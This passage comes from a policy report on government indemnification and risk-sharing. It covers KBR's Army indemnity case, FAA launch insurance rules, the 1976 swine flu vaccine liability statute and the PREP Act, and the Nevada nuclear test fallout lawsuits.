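KBR had meanwhile spent more than $30 million on lawyers. The Army could have taken over the defense but said its policy was to stay neutral. It also rejected KBR's requests for indemnification in 2011 and did not pay the bills that followed. The Washington Times (2014) reported that a federal court dismissed KBR's first lawsuit over the money for lack of jurisdiction, so the company went to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over military contracts.

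The Army argued that it had never meant to cover claims arising from KBR's own misconduct. The board rejected this argument in August 2015. In *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc.*, Delman explained that the clause lists what a contractor loses when its principal officials misbehave, and claims by outsiders are not on the list. The board did not decide whether KBR had done anything wrong, because the indemnity would apply even if it had.

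The ruling follows the plain wording of the clause, which the Army had chosen. Even so, LaPlante told Congress seven years later that contractors could be indemnified only if they had not caused the loss through willful misconduct or lack of good faith. That condition applies under the research clause, but not to claims by outsiders under the Public Law 85-804 clause.

The board decided only that the indemnity covered KBR's legal expenses and left the amount open. The watchdog group POGO, in *Army Ordered to Pay KBR's Legal Expenses*, described the ruling as an order to reimburse the full $30 million. In 2018 KBR still described the expenses as billable to the government, subject to an audit.

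It is hard to tell whether the indemnity made KBR less careful. An indemnity might encourage a contractor to delay reporting a hazard, but KBR still had reasons to be careful. Its own employees worked at the plant, and some of them also brought claims over the powder. KBR also risked its reputation, years of unreimbursed legal bills, and any claim the government might bring. The Army was responsible for supervising the work, but if the soldiers were right, it learned of the danger months after KBR did.

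### What the government's records show

KBR's indemnity became widely known because soldiers sued, but most others attract little attention. GAO asked the military services and several defense agencies for every indemnity request they received between fiscal 2008 and 2022.

| Agency | Requests | Approved | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 281 | 265 | 0 |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 30 | 28 | 2 |
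| Air Force | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Missile Defense Agency | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 348 | 328 | 4 |

The outcome of the other 16 requests, all to the Navy, is unknown. Only 34 of the 348 used the research statute. The agencies reported no final denials and no payments.

The true number of requests is probably higher. The Air Force could supply figures only from 2014, and the Navy's for 2008 were incomplete. Only the Navy provided data on classified requests, reporting 42. The department has no central system for tracking indemnities and told GAO that it did not plan to create one because it had not needed the information.

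Congress used to receive annual reports. According to the Congressional Record, the 1995 report listed 35 new open-ended liabilities and described their possible cost only as "millions of dollars," without estimating any of them individually. The Air Force withheld the details of one because it was classified. Congress repealed the reporting requirement in 1998. The executive order still calls for a report, but defense officials say the repeal means they no longer have to prepare one for the whole department.

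A reporting requirement returned briefly because of KBR. After the Oregon verdict, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote a provision that required the Defense Department to name each contractor it indemnified for injuries or deaths and to justify the decision. The provision, reproduced in Wifcon's *Reports on Use of Indemnification Agreements*, covered only fiscal 2013 through 2016 and exempted indemnification under the research statute. GAO overlooked this requirement when it wrote that the department had not had to report since 1998.

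### Whether no payouts means no cost

KBR's case is a reason to doubt the reported lack of payments, which makes these indemnities look almost free. The board ruled in 2015, well within the period that GAO examined, that the Army owed KBR an indemnity, yet the Army reported no spending on indemnities. Either the Army had still not paid by 2022, or it had paid and not recorded the money as an indemnity payment.

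Even if the figure is right, 15 years is too short a period to measure the cost of rare disasters. Suppose the indemnified programs together have a 2 percent chance each year of an accident costing the government $10 billion. They would have a 74 percent chance of getting through 15 years without one, but the expected cost would still be $200 million a year. Some claims also take much more than 15 years to arrive. A court was still enforcing the wartime aviation fuel contracts in 2023.

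Indemnities under Public Law 85-804 do not appear in the government's accounts when they are granted, because agencies have to record a possible liability only after an event that might lead to a loss. An official who grants one therefore spends nothing from this year's budget, while refusing one can delay a program. This may help explain why agencies approve nearly all requests.

Defenders of the practice can fairly reply that the government would bear some of this cost anyway. A contractor without an indemnity would raise its price to cover the risk or refuse the work, and the government can absorb a large loss more easily than any company. This is a good reason to grant some indemnities, but only when insurers will not cover the risk at a reasonable price. The Navy's first refusal shows that officials and contractors can disagree about whether a risk meets that condition.

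NASA, which also uses Public Law 85-804, made a more careful arrangement for its Space Launch System rocket and Orion spacecraft. All six main contractors relied on the same small group of insurers, which wanted to withdraw because one accident could trigger every policy at once. NASA, the contractors and the insurers arranged a single policy for the whole project. NASA indemnified only losses above that policy's limit and specified which phases of a mission the indemnity covered. The insurers had to price the first layer of risk, so at least that part of the cost was known before any accident.

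## Commercial space launch and shared risk in three layers

When a company launches a rocket under a federal license, its insurers pay first for any harm to the public, the government may pay next, and the company owes whatever is left. Congress made these layers the general rule for licensed launches in 1988, and NASA negotiated a similar arrangement for its Space Launch System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues the licenses, sets the amount of insurance the company must buy by estimating how much damage an accident could reasonably do.

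Congress had two main reasons for sharing the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) traces the law partly to two treaties, from 1967 and 1972, which make the United States liable to other countries for damage from its launches, including private ones. Congress also wanted American companies to be able to compete with foreign rivals whose governments indemnified them. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* found in 2012 that China, France and Russia set no limit on what they would pay.

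### The three layers

The operator must first insure against the maximum probable loss, the largest loss the FAA reasonably expects from the launch, or show that it can cover that loss itself. The requirement cannot exceed $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property, and it can be lower if insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable cost. The policy must also cover the government, which helps protect the Treasury against a claim under the treaties.

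The government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars above the required insurance. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) put that layer at $3.1 billion in 2017, and inflation has since raised it to about $4 billion. Above that amount, whoever is legally liable must pay. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, the launch law does not cap what injured people can recover.

Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, has needed $500 million of insurance for a flight. The table shows who would pay after accidents of three sizes.

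| Harm to the public | Insurers | Government, if Congress agrees | SpaceX | SpaceX, if Congress refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $6 billion | $500 million | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $5.5 billion |

Congress has not set aside money for the second layer. Under the statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan once a court finds that claims may exceed the required insurance. The Senate must consider the plan within 60 days and can debate it for no more than 10 hours, but the House has no such deadline. The plan cannot exceed $1.5 billion for one accident, a figure Congress never linked to inflation. After a $3 billion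 Starship accident, the plan would therefore fall $1 billion short of what the government layer is supposed to cover.

The government cannot pay for harm caused by the operator's willful misconduct. If SpaceX knowingly launched a rocket with a disabled safety system, it would have to pay for any harm its insurance did not cover.

The government layer applies only if the FAA receives a complete license application by September 30, 2028. Congress extended the deadline from 2025 in a defense bill, as SpaceNews reported in December 2024. This was at least the ninth extension since 1999. These short renewals give Congress far more chances to change the terms than it has under the Price-Anderson Act, which runs to 2065. But Congress often attaches them to large bills it has to pass anyway, which leaves little room for debate about launch insurance.

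### Cross-waivers among the participants

The companies involved in a launch sign cross-waivers, agreements in which each gives up its right to sue the others for its losses. The FAA's rules, in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, require these agreements among the operator, its customers, and all their contractors and subcontractors. Each bears its own property losses and the cost of injuries to its own employees, whoever was at fault.

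If a badly made valve causes an explosion that destroys a $300 million satellite, the owner cannot sue the launch company or the valve maker, so it has to insure the satellite or absorb the loss. The government signs a waiver too, but it can still collect from the launch company's insurance for damage to government property. Paying passengers give up their claims for their own injuries. None of these waivers applies to willful misconduct.

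The waivers mean that a small supplier doesn't have to insure against the loss of a whole rocket and everything on board. They also remove a reason for the supplier to be careful. A dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere, but that threat is weaker in a market where SpaceX conducts about five of every six American launches.

### How the FAA estimates the loss

The FAA's rules define a reasonably expected loss by its probability. The required insurance for harm to the public should be large enough that claims have only a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding it. For government property and personnel, the threshold is 1 in 100,000, because the government accepts more risk than people not involved in the launch.

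The FAA explained in a report to Congress that it sets this amount by simulating thousands of accidents, covering each way the rocket could fail and each moment when it might. The software predicts where the fragments would land and counts the deaths and serious injuries. The FAA then plots the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on, and finds the number of casualties at the 1 in 10 million threshold. The FAA uses these probabilities because an average would not distinguish a launch with a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring one person from a launch with a 1 in 10 million chance of injuring 100, which could lead to much larger claims.

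It multiplies that number by $3 million per casualty and usually adds 25 percent for property damage. Suppose the simulations for a hypothetical launch show a 1 in 1 million chance of at least 5 casualties and a 1 in 10 million chance of at least 14. The operator would need $52.5 million of insurance, close to the $51 million average for the five active licenses the FAA issued in 2016. The table shows how the amount would change under different assumptions.

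| Assumptions | Casualties | Cost of each | Added for property | Required insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current method | 14 | $3 million | 25 percent | $52.5 million |
| Property factor used until about 2016 | 14 | $3 million | 50 percent | $63 million |
| Twice the cost per casualty | 14 | $6 million | 25 percent | $105 million |
| Threshold of 1 in 1 million | 5 | $3 million | 25 percent | $18.8 million |

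The FAA normally sets separate insurance amounts for preparing a rocket on the ground and for flying it, and a Starship license order (FAA, 2024) defines ground operations separately. Wccftech's *SpaceX's Starship No Longer Fully Reusable, Requires $548 Million Insurance Coverage* reported that SpaceX needed $500 million in coverage for a flight and $48 million for work on the ground.

At $3.75 million per casualty, including property, $500 million corresponds to about 133 casualties. This probably understates the number in the FAA's simulations, because $500 million is also the most the law lets the FAA require. Zafar, in *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval On Condition Of $500 Million*, reports that the FAA set the same amount for Starship's ninth flight, although the area a failure could endanger had nearly doubled since the eighth. If the limit is holding the requirement down,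 the chance that claims will reach the government layer is higher than 1 in 10 million, and the public does not know how much higher.

### GAO's criticisms and the FAA's changes

In 2012, GAO found problems with all three parts of the calculation. The FAA estimated casualties from a single accident scenario, while insurers simulated tens of thousands. The agency added a flat 50 percent for property damage, which was too much in some cases. It had also valued a casualty at $3 million since 1988, a figure GAO thought was probably too low.

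By 2016 the FAA had adopted the simulations and halved the property factor, which corrected errors that had made insurance too expensive. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) noted that both changes tended to reduce the insurance operators had to buy. But the FAA did not correct the $3 million figure, which was too low and so exposed taxpayers to more risk. Research the FAA had commissioned suggested roughly doubling the figure, and inflation alone would have raised it to about $8 million by now. The FAA said it had more urgent work, such as reviewing license applications, and that may well be true.

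In 2018 GAO added that the FAA had not reconsidered its probability thresholds after changing the method, even though those thresholds determine how the operator and the government divide the risk. The FAA also knew little about what operators paid for insurance, because the industry was reluctant to share its prices. Estimating property damage as a percentage can badly underestimate the loss if a rocket hits something expensive but unoccupied, such as a neighboring launch pad.

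#### The industry's proposal

In 2023, the FAA asked a committee drawn largely from the space industry for advice. The committee's report, *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (FAA, 2024), recommended raising the probability threshold to 1 in 1 million, which would reduce the required insurance, and keeping the figure of $3 million per casualty. An earlier advisory group had worked with the FAA on increasing that figure to $5 million.

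The committee's best argument is that the FAA did not base its threshold on an actuarial calculation. In 1996 the FAA expected the chance of any public casualty at a federal launch site to be no more than about 1 in 1 million. A threshold at that level would have produced a maximum probable loss of zero, so the FAA chose 1 in 10 million to ensure that operators had to buy some insurance. The committee is right, but the 1 in 1 million threshold it chose has no better actuarial basis. It chose that figure partly to match a safety limit that measures the risk to one individual, not the chance of a very large loss.

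The committee also noted that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 had injured no member of the uninvolved public. That safety record is good, but it is too short to settle a dispute about probabilities this small. Even if each launch had a 0.3 percent chance of injuring someone, there would be about a 5 percent chance of no injuries in 1,000 launches.

Its complaint about secrecy is more persuasive. The committee asked for full access to reports on the software behind the estimates, and the FAA refused without explaining why. Operators therefore cannot easily check the FAA's figures or see which features of a launch add most to the risk. If they could, they might choose a safer route or site so they could buy less insurance.

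#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the FAA told GAO that it had finished reviewing the committee's recommendations and had done its own research on the cost of a casualty. The FAA planned to propose new insurance rules in early 2026. The rules in force in August 2026 still used the 1 in 10 million threshold.

The FAA settled one of GAO's complaints in May 2026 by choosing the more detailed of its two simulation programs as the preferred tool for every launch. GAO closed that recommendation but left open the three about the thresholds, the cost to operators and the government, and consultation with industry and insurers.

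The FAA also began charging for launches and reentries in 2026. PolicyRisk's *SpaceX Beware* (2026) explains that the fee depends on payload weight, up to a maximum, and helps pay for licensing and oversight. The fee does not rise with the risk of the launch, so it is not a premium for the government's promise.

### Whether operators should pay for the government layer

Operators pay nothing for the second layer, whereas reactor owners must fund theirs through retrospective premiums after an accident. But if the FAA's estimates are accurate, the subsidy is tiny. A 1 in 10 million chance of a $4 billion payment has an expected cost of $400 per launch. Even if the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected cost would be only $40,000.

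The larger concern is that nobody has to risk money on those estimates. A simulation can leave out a type of accident, and the FAA generally excludes toxic releases and blast waves that do damage far from the rocket, reasoning that its safety rules already control them. An insurer covering losses above $500 million would have a strong reason to look for such gaps. The government has less reason to look because the officials who make the estimates do not pay for mistakes.

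Private insurers could take on some of this risk. In 2014 GAO reported that they would generally cover up to about $500 million per launch, while the FAA required an average of about $82 million. The FAA's industry committee considered $300 million to $400 million of coverage unrealistic if every operator had to buy it. Both may be right, because insurers that can cover one large launch may not have the capacity to cover the whole industry. That possible shortage is a reason to phase in higher requirements and watch the price of coverage, but the FAA has not been collecting prices.

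No claim has ever exceeded an operator's insurance, so nobody knows how quickly Congress would pay or whether it would pay in full. Injured people could wait years for compensation. The uncertainty gives a large operator some reason to be careful, since it would owe whatever Congress refused to cover.

### Who pays and who is watching

In the first layer, a private insurer prices each operator's risk, which does not happen under the Department of Energy's nuclear indemnity. The amount of insurance required also depends on the danger. Wccftech's *SpaceX Starship Launch Insurance Requirement Jumps To $198 Million* reported that the FAA had raised the requirement for Starship test flights from $100 million to $198 million. Without data on premiums, it is harder to tell whether insurers also charge careful operators less, and evidence from other industries on how well insurers monitor their customers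 is mixed.

The private layer also has gaps. For an orbital launch, the required coverage can end 30 days after the rocket releases its payload. The government layer then covers claims from the first dollar, again only if Congress provides the money. It does the same for risks that insurers will not cover at a reasonable price.

Insurers have paid the few third-party claims so far, and these claims came to a small fraction of the required coverage. An operator that causes an accident still loses its rocket and may lose customers. The FAA can also suspend its license and fine it up to $100,000 a day for each violation. In 2024 the agency proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX over two launches, a small sum for a company of that size.

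The FAA does not buy the launches it licenses, so it is more independent of launch companies than the Department of Energy is of its contractors. But Congress has told it to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches, and its space office had only 158 employees in August 2024. In July 2026, the agency proposed a rule that would let it waive some environmental requirements to speed up licensing (FAA, *LIFTOFF*, 2026).

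## The 1976 swine flu vaccine and a government that took the manufacturers' place

Unlike launch companies, which can usually insure the first layer of their liability to the public, the four companies making a swine flu vaccine in the summer of 1976 could not buy liability insurance. They refused to supply the vaccine without protection, so Congress made the United States the only defendant in lawsuits over it. Injured people could still sue under the state law that would have applied to the manufacturers, and by the end of 1983 the government had paid them more than $73 million.

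### Why the insurers withdrew

A recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died in early 1976 during an outbreak of a flu virus that seemed to match the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate almost everyone in the country, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) asked manufacturers for 200 million doses.

The manufacturers were already worried about a 1974 case, *Reyes v. Wyeth*, in which an appeals court upheld a $200,000 award to an infant who caught polio after taking Wyeth's vaccine. Wyeth had packed a printed warning with every shipment, but the clinic never passed it on to the parents. The court ruled that in a mass vaccination program the manufacturer had to make sure the warning reached the parents.

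*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that HEW's next secretary commissioned, reports that insurers were more concerned about the cost of defending lawsuits. A liability insurer normally has to defend its customer even against a baseless claim. If 200 million doses led to one such claim per 10,000, and each cost $5,000 to defend, insurers would spend $100 million even if they won every case. They had no experience to help them estimate the real numbers, which is also one reason some insurers now give for excluding AI from coverage.

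On June 25 an insurance trade association told HEW that the manufacturers would get no coverage for the vaccine and that their existing policies would end five days later. HEW officials were shocked, although Merck's insurer had warned the company in April. HEW had discussed the program with the manufacturers but never with the insurers.

The insurers' fear turned out to be reasonable. About 1 in 11,000 people who received the vaccine filed a claim. At that rate, 200 million doses would have led to roughly 18,000 claims.

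### How the manufacturers got their protection

HEW first offered to take over the duty to warn patients. The manufacturers accepted responsibility for their own negligence but wanted protection against everything else, including the cost of baseless lawsuits. The Anti-Deficiency Act prevented HEW from promising that in a contract. On May 24 Merrell, the smallest of the four companies, broke off negotiations. It was due to make a quarter of the vaccine, so HEW reluctantly asked Congress for the power to indemnify the manufacturers.

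Members of Congress suspected that the insurers were bluffing, and Representative Henry Waxman asked whether they were using the threat of a pandemic to charge higher premiums. Under pressure, the insurers proposed a very expensive plan, and some manufacturers showed interest. But the plan's sponsors could not find enough insurers to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer, and they gave up on July 30. This is fairly strong evidence that the insurance was unavailable, because a seller who is only bargaining does not usually withdraw when the customer is interested.

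It is harder to tell whether the manufacturers would have held out. One HEW official told Neustadt and Fineberg that companies had been leaving the vaccine business for years for reasons unrelated to liability. The manufacturers also kept producing vaccine during the dispute, which suggests they expected a deal. But they refused to bottle the roughly 100 million doses they held in bulk, which ended any hope of starting vaccinations in the summer.

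The bill moved quickly after an unexplained respiratory disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For four days in early August, swine flu seemed a possible cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out on August 5, but by then the bill had enough momentum to pass. Congressional staff had replaced the unpopular indemnity with substitution. This also relieved the insurers of the work they feared most, because government employees would process the claims and defend the lawsuits.

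### What the statute gave each side

President Ford signed the *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* on August 12. Anyone injured by the vaccine could sue only the United States, under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), which does not allow jury trials. This protected the manufacturers, as well as clinics and health workers who gave the vaccine free of charge and used the required consent form.

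For swine flu vaccine claims, Congress changed the usual rules of the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) in two ways that helped the injured. Claimants could sue the government on any theory available against the manufacturer under state law, including strict liability, which the FTCA does not otherwise allow. The government also could not invoke the discretionary function exception, which Congress later left in place for claims by victims of nuclear tests.

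In return, the manufacturers could make no profit on the swine flu vaccine. If the government paid a claim because a manufacturer had been negligent or had broken its contract, the government could sue that manufacturer for the damages and legal costs. HEW had to report to Congress twice a year on these recoveries and explain any decision not to seek one.

Even a manufacturer that a court found negligent might have lost little of its own money, because the government had also paid for the manufacturers' insurance. That weakens what otherwise looks like a good way to pay the injured without excusing carelessness. GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* (1979) found that the manufacturers had $230 million of coverage. The government funded the first $10 million, which the manufacturers held as self-insurance, and paid an $8.7 million premium for the rest.

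### Guillain-Barré syndrome and the claims

Feikens, a federal judge, recounted in a later case that vaccinations began on October 1, 1976, and that the government suspended them on December 16. More than 45 million people had received the vaccine. The feared pandemic never came, but some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal.

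The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) gives the risk as about 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 200,000 according to a newer study. Those rates imply 225 to 450 cases among the people vaccinated. Doctors reported about 500, but some of those patients would have fallen ill without the vaccine.

The government was slow to pay. By December 1978, people had filed more than 3,000 claims for a total of $3.16 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, for a total of $36,600. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) counted almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits. The Justice Department had taken an average of 403 days to recommend what to do with a claim, partly because claimants sent information late and partly because the department had too few medical reviewers. Payments had passed $73 million by December 1983, or about $1.60 for each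 person vaccinated. One man's lawsuit was still before an appeals court in 1987, 11 years after the program (Arnold, 1987).

#### The decision to stop arguing about fault

Most of the successful claimants benefited from a policy that the statute did not require. In June 1978 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of HEW, announced that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would not have to prove negligence, only that the vaccine had caused their illness. His reasons were that the consent form had not mentioned the syndrome and that the government had urged millions of people to get the vaccine.

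The Justice Department then accepted liability whenever the illness began within 10 weeks of vaccination. That limit came from the Centers for Disease Control, whose monitoring had revealed the link between the vaccine and the illness and led to the suspension of vaccinations. The government thus paid claims based on evidence its own scientists had collected. At Hanford, by contrast, the government kept the releases secret for decades and then paid contractors to dispute causation.

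People with other illnesses, or whose symptoms started later, nearly always lost. The National Research Council found only six exceptions, and some owed a lot to luck. One woman won $324,276 although doctors diagnosed her six months after her vaccination. The government's lawyer had failed to object to her main scientific witness, whose theory several other courts had rejected.

Without Califano's policy, the outcome of claims would have depended heavily on the consent form. The form warned of "severe or potentially fatal reactions" without naming any, and most courts that considered this warning found it adequate. But one appeals court held that under Iowa law Merrell would have been strictly liable for a man's severe reaction because the form did not name the risk. The statute gave people a fair chance to argue their case, and Califano's policy made those with Guillain-Barré syndrome much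 more likely to be compensated.

#### Whether the government recovered anything

The government appears never to have recovered money from a manufacturer for an injury, though in 1979 GAO thought it still might. The government could recover only for negligence or breach of contract, and it was paying most claims without asking who was at fault. Guillain-Barré syndrome also seems to have been a rare effect of properly made vaccine, so a manufacturer could not have prevented it by being more careful.

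For the same reason, the episode provides little evidence about whether substitution makes companies careless. The manufacturers could still damage their reputations and faced a small risk of having to repay the government. Federal regulators supervised production, and the Centers for Disease Control watched for side effects.

### The programs that replaced it

Congress meant the 1976 statute to be temporary but has since created two permanent systems. KFF, a health policy research group, compares them in *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). The first came in 1986, after lawsuits over childhood vaccines had driven some manufacturers out of the market. It covers routine vaccines and gets its money from a tax on each dose. The second, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, covers vaccines, drugs and other products that the Secretary of Health and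 Human Services lists in an emergency declaration.

| | 1976 statute | 1986 program | PREP Act fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Federal judge | Special master, a court officer | Health department staff |
| What the injured must prove | Grounds for liability under state law; for Guillain-Barré syndrome, only causation | A listed injury within a set time, or causation on the balance of the evidence | Direct causation by "compelling" evidence, unless the injury is on an official list |
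| Appeal to a court | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claimant's lawyer | Claimant pays | Program usually pays | Claimant pays |
| Who can take action against the manufacturer | The government, for negligence or breach of contract | The claimant, after using the program and with limits | The claimant, for willful misconduct only |

Besides manufacturers, the PREP Act protects distributors, the people who plan a program, those who prescribe or give the product, and the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2008). In 1976 the government replaced the companies as defendant, but under the PREP Act it shares their immunity.

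The exception for willful misconduct is very narrow. Claimants must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. They generally cannot sue a manufacturer over conduct that federal drug regulators oversee, unless the government has already taken successful enforcement action. Senator Edward Kennedy, whose subcommittee had helped rush the 1976 statute through, called the program a "Christmas present to the drug industry and a bag of coal to everyday Americans," as Carrier Management (2020) reported.

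### The fund's record on Covid-19

Few people who have asked the PREP Act fund for help with a Covid-19 injury have received any money. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the fund, gives these figures for June 1, 2026, in *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| Covid-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Not yet decided | 6,745 |
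| Denied because medical records were missing | 2,944 |
| Denied because the claimant missed the deadline | 2,633 |
| Denied because the claimant did not prove a covered injury | 1,457 |
| Denied because the fund does not cover the product | 264 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid | 60 |

The number of claims paid had risen to 62 by July 1, according to mctlaw, a law firm that represents claimants. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (thevaccinecourt, 2026), an advocate's tally, puts the total for the first 60 at $7.45 million, most of it from one payment of $5.9 million.

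HRSA rejected about three-quarters of the denied claims over missing records or a missed deadline, without deciding whether the product had caused the harm. Claimants have one year from the date of vaccination to file, even if their symptoms appear later, whereas the 1976 statute allowed about two years. They also have to collect their medical records without a paid lawyer. Weak claims may also help explain the low approval rate, since anyone can file and more than a fifth of these claims did not clearly concern a vaccine.

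The fund has done somewhat better with flu. HRSA has an official list of injuries for pandemic flu vaccines, and it paid 29 of the 499 people who filed claims, mostly over the 2009 H1N1 vaccine. Two of those paid, who had Guillain-Barré syndrome, received $2.3 million and $1.8 million. HRSA has no such list for Covid-19 vaccines, so each claimant has to prove causation, and the agency does not accept timing alone as proof.

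### Whether the injured were better off in 1976

The 1976 statute protected injured people better than the PREP Act does. Claimants could bring their case before a judge, against a defendant able to pay, and could use evidence of a faulty product or a poor warning even if nobody had acted deliberately. Before adjusting for inflation, the government paid about $1.60 per person vaccinated against swine flu, compared with about one cent per dose so far for Covid-19 vaccines. These figures exaggerate the difference between the two laws, because the vaccines had different risks and nearly half the Covid-19 claims are still undecided.

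The 1986 program is probably better than either for someone with a listed injury, since the claimant doesn't have to prove fault or depend on a policy like Califano's. KFF reports that the program has found 48 percent of decided petitions eligible and paid $4.89 billion. It has its own backlog, and its caps of $250,000 have not risen since the 1980s. Some members of Congress have proposed moving Covid-19 vaccines into it, but their bills have not advanced.

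In 1976, the lack of insurance delayed the swine flu program, so supporters of the PREP Act can argue that companies may refuse to make a new product in an emergency if they could be sued over it. But the swine flu manufacturers supplied the vaccine even though they remained liable to the government for negligence. The developers of Covid-19 vaccines, some of which used newer technology, might have insisted on more protection. A company's need for protection does not explain why the government should also be immune. In 1976 the government accepted liability for a vaccine it had urged people to take, and by 1983 it had paid about 2 percent of the $3.16 billion that claimants had sought five years earlier.

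## Nuclear test victims and a government that could not be sued

The 1976 swine flu statute stopped the government from using the discretionary function exception, which normally keeps it immune for decisions involving policy judgment. People living near the Nevada Test Site had no such statute. The United States exploded about 100 nuclear weapons in the open air there between 1951 and 1962, and the wind carried fallout, or radioactive dust, over nearby farms and towns. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn residents and had caused some of their cancers. An appeals court threw out his judgment in 1987. Soldiers and workers who had sued the test contractors lost the same year, because Congress had made the government the defendant in their cases too.

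### What the government told residents

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the test site, about 65 miles north of Las Vegas, with contractors such as Reynolds Electrical and Engineering. In the residents' lawsuit, *Allen v. United States*, Judge Jenkins (1984) compared what the Commission told the public with what Reynolds told its own workers.

In a February 1957 safety manual, Reynolds warned workers that nobody had proved any level of radiation harmless, so they should keep their exposure as small as possible. In a booklet issued at the same time, the Commission assured residents that the body repairs the effects of radiation almost as fast as they occur. The government distributed about 30,000 copies. Reynolds also explained how to wash fallout off skin with soap and water, and recommended Tide for clothes. The Commission did not mention washing clothes and told people to wait for instructions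 from its monitors. It also did not explain that dairy farmers could almost eliminate the danger from fallout in milk by feeding their cows stored feed for a few days or weeks.

The Commission's handling of a test in May 1953 was worse. Minutes after fallout reached St. George, Utah, a monitor named Frank Butrico saw his instruments go off the scale. An hour outdoors would have given someone more radiation than the Commission normally allowed its workers in a week. At least another hour passed before a radio announcer told people to go inside. Butrico showered repeatedly and changed his clothes, but nobody advised the residents to do the same.

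### The trial of 24 claims

Nearly 1,200 people sued the government in August 1979. The journalist Stranaham writes that a federal task force had unanimously concluded that fallout probably caused a small number of deaths and illnesses and that the government should accept responsibility for them. The White House disbanded the task force, and the government fought the lawsuit.

Jenkins heard 24 bellwether claims in late 1982, without a jury. The hardest issue was causation, because a cancer caused by radiation looks the same as any other. The government had also failed to measure each resident's radiation dose, and Jenkins decided that it should not benefit from that failure. He cited a case in which two people drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. The court made the hotel prove that it was not responsible for the deaths, because a lifeguard could have testified about what happened.

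Under his test, claimants had to show that they had probably received more than natural background radiation, that radiation can cause their type of cancer, and that they had lived near the site during the testing. He also considered their age and how long the cancer took to appear. If the evidence linked the illness to fallout strongly enough, he could find that fallout was a substantial factor in causing it unless the government persuaded him otherwise. The Hanford plaintiffs later asked for a substantial-factor test but did not get one.

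Ten of the 24 claims succeeded. The table compares some of the results with a survey of cancer among Mormons in southern Utah, one of several studies in evidence.

| Illness, with group and period surveyed | Cases found | Cases expected | Result at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia, 1958–66 | 19 | 3.6 | Eight claims won |
| Thyroid cancer, 1972–80 | 14 | 1.7 | Won |
| Breast cancer, 1972–80 | 27 | 14.2 | Won |
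| Lymphatic cancer in women, 1972–80 | 6 | 1.9 | Lost |
| Colon cancer in women, 1972–80 | 11 | 3.7 | Lost |
| Stomach cancer, 1972–80 | 5 | 2.8 | Lost |

The leukemia evidence was the strongest. Joseph Lyon, an expert witness, testified that childhood leukemia in the Utah counties with the most fallout was 2.4 to 3.4 times as common as expected. At the higher figure, 2.4 of every 3.4 cases, or 71 percent, would not have happened without the fallout, so the fallout more likely than not caused any particular case.

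Jenkins considered other evidence along with the ratios. Breast cancer was only about twice as common as expected, but other studies had firmly linked it to radiation, especially in girls exposed between the ages of 10 and 19. The woman with colon cancer also had intestinal polyps, which could also explain her cancer.

He did make one statistical mistake. He wrote that if chance would produce a result only 1 time in 19, the result is almost 95 percent certain to have another cause. The calculation does not show that, because it assumes that chance alone produced the result. But the figures for leukemia, thyroid cancer and breast cancer passed a much stricter test, so the mistake probably did not change who won.

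The judge awarded $100,000 to a woman who had survived thyroid cancer and $625,000 to the family of Arthur Bruhn, who died of leukemia at 47. Nine awards totaled $2.66 million, and he had not yet set the tenth.

### Why a missing warning counted as policy

Jenkins had avoided the discretionary function exception by distinguishing the decision to test bombs, which he could not review, from the work of staff who measured fallout and informed the public. Weeks later the Supreme Court rejected that distinction in a case about federal approval of aircraft that had caught fire. It ruled that the exception depends on the nature of a decision, not the rank of the person who makes it.

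Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, applied that ruling for the appeals court and reversed all nine judgments. Congress had told the Commission to protect public health but let it decide how. The Commission had then adopted a safety plan and an information plan for each test. Neither Jenkins nor the plaintiffs could identify a specific instruction in those plans that the staff had ignored. The plaintiffs were in effect arguing that the government should have made better plans. Logan thought this was probably true but not enough, because the exception applies even to negligent decisions. It also applies if officials never considered giving a warning.

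Judge McKay agreed reluctantly. He thought the choices involved policy because the Commission had to decide how to inform people without alarming them, and how to use a limited budget and staff. It decided, for example, not to test milk samples, "in order to avoid arousing public concern." McKay called the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) "largely a false promise" for anything much more serious than a car accident, and said that only Congress could help the victims.

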